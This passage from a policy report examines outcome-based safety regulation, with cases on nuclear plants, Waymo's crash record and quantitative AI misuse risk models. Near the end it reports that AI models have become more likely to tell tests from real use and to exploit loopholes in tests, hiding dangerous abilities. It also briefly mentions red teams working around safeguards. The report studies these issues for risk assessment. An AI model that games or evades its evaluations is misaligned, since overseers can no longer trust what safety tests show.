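The worldwide record is less reassuring. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five had melted down in the three best-known accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the American benchmark. The rate falls to about one per 4,800 if the three Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident because the same tsunami caused them. Neither figure is a fair test of American predictions, because Chernobyl was a Soviet design that never had to meet American goals.

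American experience alone cannot show whether the country's power reactors meet the goal or badly miss it. Since Three Mile Island in 1979, they have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another accident of that kind. The chance of such a record would be about two in three if accidents occurred at the benchmark rate, and still about one in seven if they occurred five times as often.

The estimates can still be useful. An operator who learns from one that a single pump contributes a third of the predicted risk knows what to fix, even if the total is wrong. But Coglianese and Nash warn that a broad target for nuclear safety can bring back detailed rules if the regulator has to approve how a firm models its plant. The firm then has much less freedom in proving that the reactor is safe than in building it.

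The NRC has been trying to give such estimates a larger role in licensing. In 2019 Congress gave it until the end of 2027 to write a licensing rule suitable for any type of new reactor. Under Part 53, the rule the NRC proposed in October 2024, an applicant would propose both a measure of the plant's overall risk and the level it aims to meet, and the NRC would decide whether to accept them. The provider of triage software under the EU AI Act also proposes its own limit, but no one could run the reactor until an expert regulator had agreed to the applicant's limit.

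### Flexible rules can produce more paperwork

Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues found in *How deregulation can become overregulation* that flexible rules can lead to more box-ticking, which supporters of rewarding results often hope to end. They drew on interviews from 2017 with 35 people at Norwegian fish farming companies and 10 officers on coastal cargo ships. The law in both industries is fairly simple and requires each company to run a safety management system that suits its work.

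Many companies had created far more paperwork than the law required. One ship's officer described replacing a few simple sheets with 23 binders. Another complained that the company had bought a system written for a large offshore vessel, so the crew had to rewrite the procedures to match their work. An auditor criticised one crew for not planning each voyage separately, although the crew said the voyages were all the same.

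Størkersen and colleagues identify three causes of the growth in safety paperwork. Practical skill is hard to audit, so companies convert it into documents. Managers fear blame after an accident and want a procedure for everything, even for the requirement that forklift drivers have a licence. And when an auditor finds a fault, adding another procedure is often the easiest way to close the case. Private certifiers and insurers made this worse at the fish farms by demanding more than the government did.

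The article deliberately leaves out what people liked about their safety systems, so it can't show how common the problem is. It does mention one fish farming company whose staff were happy with a simple system. People call the Norwegian rules "goal-based", but they are management duties, so the findings are most directly evidence against management duties.

Rewarding developers for lowering estimated risk could create a lot of paperwork. A developer that had to defend an estimate would need to document its tests, assumptions and calculations, and a nervous manager would probably ask for extra tests and documents. The developer would need less paperwork if an outsider counted actual injuries, because it would not have to prove how it had achieved its result.

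### Why some targets work better than others

The National Academies committee advises regulators to choose a type of rule based on the problem, the industry and their own abilities. The table turns this advice into four questions and applies them to the five cases.

| Case | Can anyone observe the result? | How often does the harm occur? | Who produces the number? | How able was the regulator? |
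|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel engines | Yes, at the exhaust | Whenever the engine runs | A laboratory, in a test the maker can predict | Missed Volkswagen's cheating for years |
| Leaky homes | Only after damage begins | Often, but years later | Nobody | Could not enforce vague standards |
| Bank loans | Yes, when borrowers default | A few per cent of loans a year | The bank | Checked models one at a time |
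| Oil platforms | Yes for injuries, rarely for disasters | Disasters are decades apart | The operator | Large expert staff |
| Nuclear plants | Almost never | A few accidents in the industry's history | The operator, using a model | Expert staff, but little experience to check against |

The diesel and banking cases show that rules based on results can fail even when the results are frequent and visible. Carmakers controlled the test conditions and banks produced their own loan estimates, and nobody checked the claimed results thoroughly enough against the real ones. Regulators could have tested cars on the road, and they could compare loan estimates with later defaults. However, Behn and colleagues point out that a supervisor reviewing one bank's model had data on far fewer loans than their study did, and could not see the interest rates.

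The committee cites the EPA's limit on mercury from power plants as an example of a better target. Scientists understand how mercury harms people, power plants emit a large share of it, and instruments can measure it as it leaves the chimney. The plant can choose how to meet the limit, and the regulator measures something close to the harm it wants to prevent.

The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* notes that when the real danger is hard to measure, regulators may settle for something that is easy to count. It cautions that near misses, for example, may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to serve as an enforceable target, and recommends using them to learn whether rules are working.

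Giving the regulator enough expertise may be the hardest condition to meet. The American pipeline agency struggled to hire people who could judge risk analyses, partly because private firms paid more. It also relied on state inspectors who were used to checklists. Canada's energy regulator said it could need nearly a year to audit one operator's management systems. An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies.

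Firms can also game safeguard rules and management duties. The committee cites a study in which some small firms moved dangerous chemicals off-site to stay below the threshold for a required risk plan, and stored some of them in unsafe conditions. It also found that management rules are linked to lower risk in some settings, but that the effect may fade as planning becomes a formality.

The fourth premise is therefore most likely to be true when harm is common, shows up soon, and someone other than the firm reports it to the regulator. The dosing software could meet the first two conditions, because 10 or 30 injuries per 100,000 patients would soon show up across many hospitals. The third would be harder to meet, since a hospital might not realise that a wrong dose had caused an injury, or might not want to report it. If the regulator relied instead on Firm B's own simulation of patient injuries,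 it would be in much the same position as the German bank supervisors.

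## Automated driving, where harm is frequent enough to count

Harm from driving is easier to measure than harm from almost any other use of AI. Crashes are common and people notice them at once, and the police record many of them without the carmaker's help. Analysts can divide crashes by miles driven to compare fleets of different sizes, and can use human drivers on the same streets as a baseline. The third premise of the argument for rewarding results is that net risk can be measured well enough to act on. If that premise fails for driving, it is unlikely to hold for hiring tools or chatbots.

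Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now gives more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week in American cities.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers in the same places:

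| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023. About 3 of Waymo's crashes caused serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have had 58 such crashes. Waymo counts every crash in which its car made contact, whoever was at fault.

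The figures for human drivers come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo limits them to passenger vehicles on surface streets (ordinary roads, not freeways) in the areas where it operates. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, so Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most.

It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. An analyst who compared a taxi fleet's record with the first figure would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it was.

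Unreported crashes are harder to deal with. Waymo must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) every crash with an alleged injury, but human drivers often settle minor crashes privately. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo would still have 74 per cent fewer injury crashes. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

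A more serious objection is that the baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, some in old cars with few safety features. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its service changes present conditions, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It also cites an insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, though the study can't separate out drunk drivers.

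The data also give some evidence on countervailing risk, such as the risk that a cautious car might brake unexpectedly and cause other drivers to run into it. Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but its cars have 48 per cent fewer of them than human drivers would. The largest improvement is at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404.

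Cheap driverless taxis might also lead people to travel more. Waymo says total driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent to cancel the benefit. That figure understates its case, at least where its cars replace human drivers, because at these rates a Waymo would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every mile a human drives to be in as many injury crashes. The case is weaker if passengers would otherwise have taken a train.

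### A check by outside researchers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested the comparison differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept only the 22 per cent that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than adjusting the human figures for unreported crashes.

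Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as the company's own figure.

The results for individual cities are less consistent. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where it had driven little, it had 4 per cent more. Waymo's own page shows 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84 per cent fewer in Austin. The two sets of figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent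 police reporting may explain the low San Francisco figure. A regulator that rewarded measured safety would therefore have to decide in advance which types of crash to count.

The study also shows how much the measurement depends on what companies disclose. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them. Even for Waymo, the researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and judge each crash by hand, a method that Teoh and colleagues call "unsustainable" as fleets grow. IIHS's president, David Harkey, thinks that the driverless cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

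These are faults in the reporting rules, and a government could correct the worst of them by requiring every operator to report its miles. The third premise holds for injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates. Two groups using different methods reached nearly the same answer, and the difference they found is far too large to be due to chance.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

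Deaths are much rarer than injuries. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, and human drivers cause r deaths per mile. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of having no deaths would be:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is no worse, an analyst needs this chance to be 5 per cent or less. That requires rn to be at least 3, so the fleet must drive at least 3/r miles, a result statisticians call the rule of three. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. NHTSA's higher estimate for 2024, about 1.2, lowers the requirement to 250 million. If human drivers become safer, the requirement rises.

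A single death makes the test much harder to pass:

| Deaths observed | Miles needed at 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Miles needed at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 250 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 395 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 525 million |

The company also has to choose the fleet's test distance in advance. Suppose it planned to stop at 250 million miles, but a death occurred and it then decided to continue to 395 million. It would have had two chances to pass, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would pass almost 8 per cent of the time instead of 5.

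A fleet that caused 82 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers would still have a 42 per cent chance of at least one death in 250 million miles, and therefore of failing the test. A regulator that required a pass before granting market access would turn away many systems that would have saved lives. Fleets also could not collect the miles without already being on the road.

Waymo's 271 million miles fall between the two mileage requirements for zero deaths, so even a record with no deaths would pass or fail depending on which year's human rate the analyst chose. National rates also include rural roads and freeways, where conditions differ greatly from those on city streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it reports them together with serious injuries. That combined figure is encouraging, but a system could in principle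 prevent many serious injuries without preventing as many deaths.

### What a software update does to the record

The calculation assumes that the same system drove all the miles. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the present version may differ from the one that drove many of those miles (reported in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In the strictest reading, every update resets the mileage to zero. Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a new version would need 15 months to drive 250 million miles, and Waymo would probably replace it long before then.

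Waymo combines data from different software versions. It argues that researchers do the same for other safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. Its published figures allow a rough check of whether updates made the cars more dangerous. In the four cities that appear in both its December 2025 and June 2026 data, Waymo's cars had about 0.71 injury crashes per million miles up to December and about 0.58 in the following six months. The updates do not seem to have increased the danger overall, though a six-month average could hide one bad version.

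Injury crashes are common enough to reveal a bad update fairly quickly. At its recent pace, Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month and has about 11 injury crashes. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 22 a month, and the company or a regulator would have good reason to investigate within weeks. Fatal crashes are so much rarer that an update that doubled the risk of death could go unnoticed for years.

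Before releasing a new version, Waymo tests it against safety criteria and sets out in a safety case why it is safe enough. It uses crash data afterwards to check whether this process worked, rather than to make the initial decision. Waymo sets the criteria itself, as a triage provider sets its own limit under the EU AI Act.

### How vehicle law uses these measures

Regulators have already written versions of net risk reduction into the rules for automated vehicles. In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that automated driving was justified only if it promised less harm than human driving. The commission called this a "positive balance of risks", and engineers now usually say "positive risk balance".

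EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to define how much residual risk is acceptable. The manufacturer must take account of accident data, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the art, where available. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

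By the rule of three, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that figure. At an average of 20 miles per hour, it would cover 600 million miles, more than twice Waymo's total. No manufacturer could do this before approval, so the evidence has to come mostly from simulations, track tests and audits. Because the figure is per hour, a vehicle that travels three times as fast has to be three times as safe per mile. One death in 10 million hours is 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles for a city taxi averaging 20 miles per hour, but 0.17 for a motorway vehicle averaging 60.

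Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to implement fully in 2027, requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the roads should be safer with them than without them. The second aim is a positive risk balance. A fleet that replaced dangerous drivers could meet it but miss the first aim by driving less safely than a good driver. Measuring the first aim requires the crash rate of good drivers, which Waymo says nobody has. Officials will have to judge it another way, such as by testing how a car responds when a child steps into the road.

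The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, already sets a standard for behaviour in particular situations. A car under the system's control must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A manufacturer could not excuse such a collision by pointing to a low average crash rate.

### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway. There were no injuries or collisions. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

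ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already paused freeway trips in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones. The DMV said the cars continued to enter construction zones despite those corrections. After California's freeway ban, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but its taxis continued to run on surface streets.

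People who judge safety by averages can argue that the ban was a mistake because the DMV looked at one hazard and ignored the total risk. In July, before these incidents, Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, said officials should judge such vehicles by data from millions of miles and not by an "isolated incident". Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and some kill road workers. If passengers now make the same trips in cars driven by people, and Waymo's freeway driving is anywhere near as safe as its street driving, the ban will cause more injuries than it prevents.

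But Waymo's 82 per cent figure covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a comparison. A car that stops safely for a cyclist in the city may still misread a line of cones at 65 miles per hour. The DMV also had evidence of a repeated fault that the company had tried and failed to correct. Three cars entered the same closure, and a fleet that shares its software can repeat a mistake wherever the same conditions occur. A regulator that waited for enough collisions to calculate a rate would leave road workers exposed to the fault in the meantime.

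Those workers also get little of the benefit. Even if Waymo's cars made freeways safer on average, they could put construction crews in more danger than before unless regulators limited how the cars behave around workers. Passenger airbags similarly increased the danger to children.

The second reading is stronger here, mainly because there was so little freeway data and the earlier correction had not worked. It would be weaker if Waymo had driven hundreds of millions of freeway miles with few injuries to anyone, including road workers. The DMV also kept the ban narrow. It allowed the city service, where the evidence was good, to continue, and did not treat the closures as proof that the cars were unsafe everywhere.

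To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards there. The condition does not require a particular sensor or another written procedure, and a better injury record on city streets would not satisfy it. The useful figure would be the share of closures Waymo's cars enter out of those they encounter, compared with the same share for human drivers. Waymo could calculate its own figure from its cars' records, but somebody would have to collect the data on human drivers.

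## Estimating the risk of a whole AI system when harm is rare

A regulator can count the injury crashes Waymo's cars have, about 11 a month, but it can't rely on counts for disasters that have happened rarely or never, such as a chatbot helping someone build a biological weapon, or an update to dosing software causing overdoses in hundreds of hospitals on the same day. Before a regulator can reward a developer for making such events less likely, someone has to estimate their probability from other evidence. The third premise, that net risk can be measured well enough to act on, is therefore much harder to defend for such events than for driving.

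### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

Britain has required safety cases for oil platforms since 1992, and AI researchers have begun to adapt them. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary company. Without safeguards, the company's AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm, so the company has to argue that the safeguards work.

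The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of risk, T. The company could express T as an expected number of deaths a year. Three further claims support it:

- The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- The risk from that route stays below T as long as the safeguards remain in place and the company follows its own policies.
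- The company will keep the safeguards in place.

Most of the work goes into supporting the second claim. Experts write a set of harmful requests representing what a novice would need to ask. A red team, a group paid to get around the safeguards, then tries to obtain useful answers, and the company records how long each success takes. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after the company bans an account, and the company adds that time to the total.

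An "uplift model" then converts the delay into harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts each year (a), the average damage from a success (D), how long different people keep trying (the distribution f), and the chance of success after time t (p). The yearly risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. The company calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and compares the difference with T. In the model, safeguards make each stage take longer, so more people give up before they succeed.

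With invented figures for 1,000 attempts a year, the results might be:

| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1 in 50,000 | 0.02 |

If each success killed 100 people, the assistant would add one expected death a year with safeguards and nine without them. With safeguards, it would pass if T were two deaths. But testing the assistant can't show how many attempts novices will make. If they made 3,000 a year instead of 1,000, the assistant would add three expected deaths and fail, even though its safeguards were just as good.

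The uplift model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false, but argue that a company can choose values that overstate the risk. For example, the model assumes that the number of attempts is fixed. A capable assistant might lead more people to try, so a cautious company would have to assume a higher number.

In the last part of the argument, the red team keeps looking for ways to defeat the safeguards after release, including methods that others have published or sold. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed T, the company has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a method that defeated every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to pass T because novices needed a long time to complete an attempt. A month would be too long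 if someone could cause the harm in a few days.

A reviewer can see from this structure which claims have weak support. Only expert judgement supports several of the most detailed claims, including that the harmful requests are representative. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs. They warn that a company can't solve this by making every guess pessimistic, because that would cause false alarms. The safety case covers only one route to harm, so a company would need a similar argument for every other serious route.

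### Multiplying the steps to an accident

A quantitative risk model splits an accident into steps and estimates the chance of each. Suppose a faulty update could make dosing software recommend tenfold overdoses in every hospital that uses it. The estimates below are invented, and each assumes that the previous step has happened.

| Step | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm writes a dangerously faulty update during the year | 2% | 20% |
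| Its tests miss the fault | 10% | 25% |
| Hospital pharmacists fail to notice in time | 5% | 20% |
| **All three** | **0.01% (1 in 10,000)** | **1% (1 in 100)** |

No single step is uncertain by more than a factor of ten, but the result is uncertain by a factor of 100.

Nuclear engineers have long added up chains of failures in this way. The research organisation SaferAI has adapted the approach to the misuse of AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

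1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these factors for a world without AI, using past cases and statistics.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to each factor, usually benchmarks (standard sets of tasks).
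5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times and combine them, which gives a range for the total damage.

A risk estimate for a whole AI system could be "a 10 per cent chance of more than $1 billion in damage next year", which a regulator could compare with a legal limit. Murray and colleagues point to American aviation rules, which limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to less than one in a billion flight hours.

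The estimates depend heavily on the fifth step, in which each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was checking, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with plenty of historical data.

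Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These specialists worked on only one kind, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required 50 sets of estimates from each person. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers relied on an AI model simulating five experts.

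On the one scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased total risk was in some cases more than ten times as high. Barrett and colleagues accept that the simulated experts may be underestimating risk throughout. They describe their results as illustrative and warn against reading them as forecasts.

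Some researchers avoid precise figures. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), which adapts probabilistic risk assessment, the technique used for nuclear plants, to AI. Analysts start from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then place the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands, each of which can cover several powers of ten. Broad bands reflect the uncertainty better than precise figures would, but two systems could fall into the same band when one is many times as dangerous as the other.

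Finding enough experts is also hard. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that structured estimation is slow and expensive and that few people understand both AI and the relevant danger. The problem is worst in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident records, while estimates of biological risk rely mainly on judgement about events that have never happened.

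### A trial with 153 novices

A controlled trial can replace one of the experts' guesses with a measurement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a dangerous virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests.

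The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, three of which formed the core of the process for producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
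| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. When the researchers later pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further in the tasks they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

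The trial does not rule out an effect of AI, because so few people finished the core tasks that the researchers would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They had planned for much higher completion rates. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed also expected higher rates, predicting 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Risk models for biology rely on predictions of this kind, and the 27 per cent figure was about five times too high.

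The models are also old, and even the newest was almost 16 months old by December 2026. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Participants got access to GPT-5 in the seventh week and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The researchers warn against using the results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

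The trial also covered only some of the steps needed to cause harm. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. An analyst could use the 1.4 figure, with its wide range, to estimate the effect of mid-2025 models on a beginner's laboratory work, but not to estimate how many people might try or how likely they are to obtain materials unnoticed.

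### What incident reports leave out

Records of real incidents would be better evidence than experts' guesses or trials, but too few good ones exist. Murray and colleagues considered using AI incident reports in their models but judged them too scarce. They added that incidents with old AI models may reveal little about new ones. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of AI-assisted scams and fraud, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

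Cybersecurity has many more records, but these are also incomplete. Barrett and colleagues explain that attackers rarely reveal their failures, that victims may hide an attack to protect their reputation, and that nobody can report an attack they haven't noticed. An analyst who knows of 50 successful attacks can't calculate the success rate without knowing how many attempts there were. The rate would be 50% if there were 100 attempts, but 0.5% if there were 10,000.

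Better data exist but are private. Murray and colleagues cite researchers who had access to more than 12,000 real cases of attackers using AI. A regulator could require companies to share such records confidentially, along with the model version, the number of times people used the model, and any failed attempts or near misses. IIHS faced a simpler form of this missing data problem when Waymo's competitors reported their crashes but not their miles.

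The absence of incidents is also evidence, but usually weak evidence. By the rule of three, ten years without a particular kind of attack would exclude only rates above about one attack every three years. That record would give even less assurance about a new model that made such attacks easier.

### Two systems that a regulator cannot rank

Suppose the range from the faulty update example, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 a year, applies to both Firm A's and Firm B's software. The experts' median estimate is 1 in 1,000 for Firm A and 1 in 2,000 for Firm B. Firm B advertises its software as twice as safe.

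The chance that Firm B's software is safer is about 58 per cent, so a regulator who trusted the medians would do only slightly better than by tossing a coin. This assumes that each true figure is equally likely to lie above or below its median, that within each half it is spread evenly over powers of ten, and that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated.

The average risks, about 1 in 465 for Firm A and 1 in 585 for Firm B, are also much closer together than the medians, because the highest values in each range contribute most to the average. A regulator that wanted to minimise expected accidents would therefore credit Firm B with about 20% less risk than Firm A, not 50% less.

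Waiting for accidents would take too long to establish the risk. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 accident-free years to show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance of an accident was below 1 in 1,000. Selling the software to 3,000 hospitals would not shorten this to one year, because a faulty update would reach all of them, so their records would not be independent.

The regulator could learn much more by studying the steps separately:

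| Uncertain step | Evidence that would narrow the range |
|---|---|
| How often the firm writes a dangerous update | A complete log of serious faults found before and after release |
| How often its tests miss one | Faults that an outside assessor plants without telling the testers |
| How often pharmacists fail to notice | Unannounced drills with simulated patients in several hospitals |

Suppose assessors plant 100 faults in each firm's updates, and Firm A's tests miss 24 while Firm B's miss 10. If the firms write dangerous updates equally often and sell to similar hospitals, Firm B's risk is less than half of Firm A's. The regulator doesn't need to know how often pharmacists notice a wrong dose to make this comparison, because that rate affects both firms equally. The ranking would reverse if Firm B wrote dangerous updates three times as often, so the regulator also needs the logs to check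 how often each firm writes them. The planted faults would also have to resemble real ones for the comparison to hold.

Murray and colleagues recommend calculating which factor contributes most to the uncertainty and studying that one first. But when Barrett and colleagues made this calculation for their cyberattack models, they found that all four factors contributed about equally, so one good trial would not have reduced the uncertainty much.

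### Missing hazards and misleading tests

One objection to these methods is that an estimate includes only the dangers somebody thought of. Murray and colleagues calculated that their lists of attackers, targets and methods could be combined in 560 ways, far too many to model. They chose mostly familiar combinations and argue that new kinds of attack will probably make up a small share of the risk over the next 12 months. That argument is reasonable for a one-year estimate, but less so for software that hospitals might use for a decade. Murray and colleagues do not estimate a model's total risk, because they found that credible estimates needed too much detail to cover everything.

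A regulator can treat the estimate as a minimum. It can still compare two similar systems, since both estimates probably omit much the same things. The comparison is less reliable if the systems differ in an important way. If Firm B's software can order and release drugs by itself while Firm A's only gives advice, Firm B's estimate probably leaves out more.

Another objection is that an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. The example safety case claims that this is not a concern, partly because models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. This part of the safety case now needs stronger evidence, although a model that recognises a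 test does not necessarily cheat on it.

Such an error would affect every scenario, just as a common-cause failure affects several safeguards. Murray and colleagues expect it to outweigh every other uncertainty in their models. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests missed an ability that makes a system 100 times as dangerous. The average risk is then 10.9 times the estimate (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100). Analysts can include this possibility in the model, and developers can keep watching the system after release. But nobody has a good way to decide whether the chance is 10 per cent or 1 per cent.

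### Disagreement and hidden weak points

Experts disagree widely about the largest risks. When 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, with a median of 5 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares these answers with those of AI models, which mostly gave about 10 per cent. The models may have been trained on many of the same texts, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

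Estimates of individual risks can also be hard to combine, because the total depends on how the risks are related. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. If each of those 18 had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would range from 10 per cent if they always happened together to 85 per cent if they were independent.

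Defenders of expert estimates can reply that people agree more when the question is narrower. Experts who disagree widely about the fate of humanity may give similar answers about whether a hospital pharmacist will notice a tenfold overdose. Experts can also explain their reasons, so others can find the step they dispute and test it. This works well for dosing software but less well for biological weapons, where some of the decisive steps depend on the intentions of people nobody has identified.

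A good estimate of total risk can hide a critical dependence on one safeguard. Suppose Firm A and Firm B both had a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, but Firm A's figure depended on pharmacists catching 95 per cent of dangerous recommendations. In a hospital with no pharmacist at night, Firm A's software would be 20 times as dangerous during those hours. Developers can reveal such weaknesses by reporting the estimate for each step and recalculating the total with each safeguard removed, as Clymer and colleagues did when they simulated the failure of every safeguard. A regulator should ask for those results as well as the total.

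### When developers estimate their own risk

A developer knows its system best, but it also has the most to gain from a low estimate of its risk. Anthropic's reports on how much AI speeds up the company's research are a recent example. Its safety policy treats a large speed-up as an early warning. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause of the speed-up.

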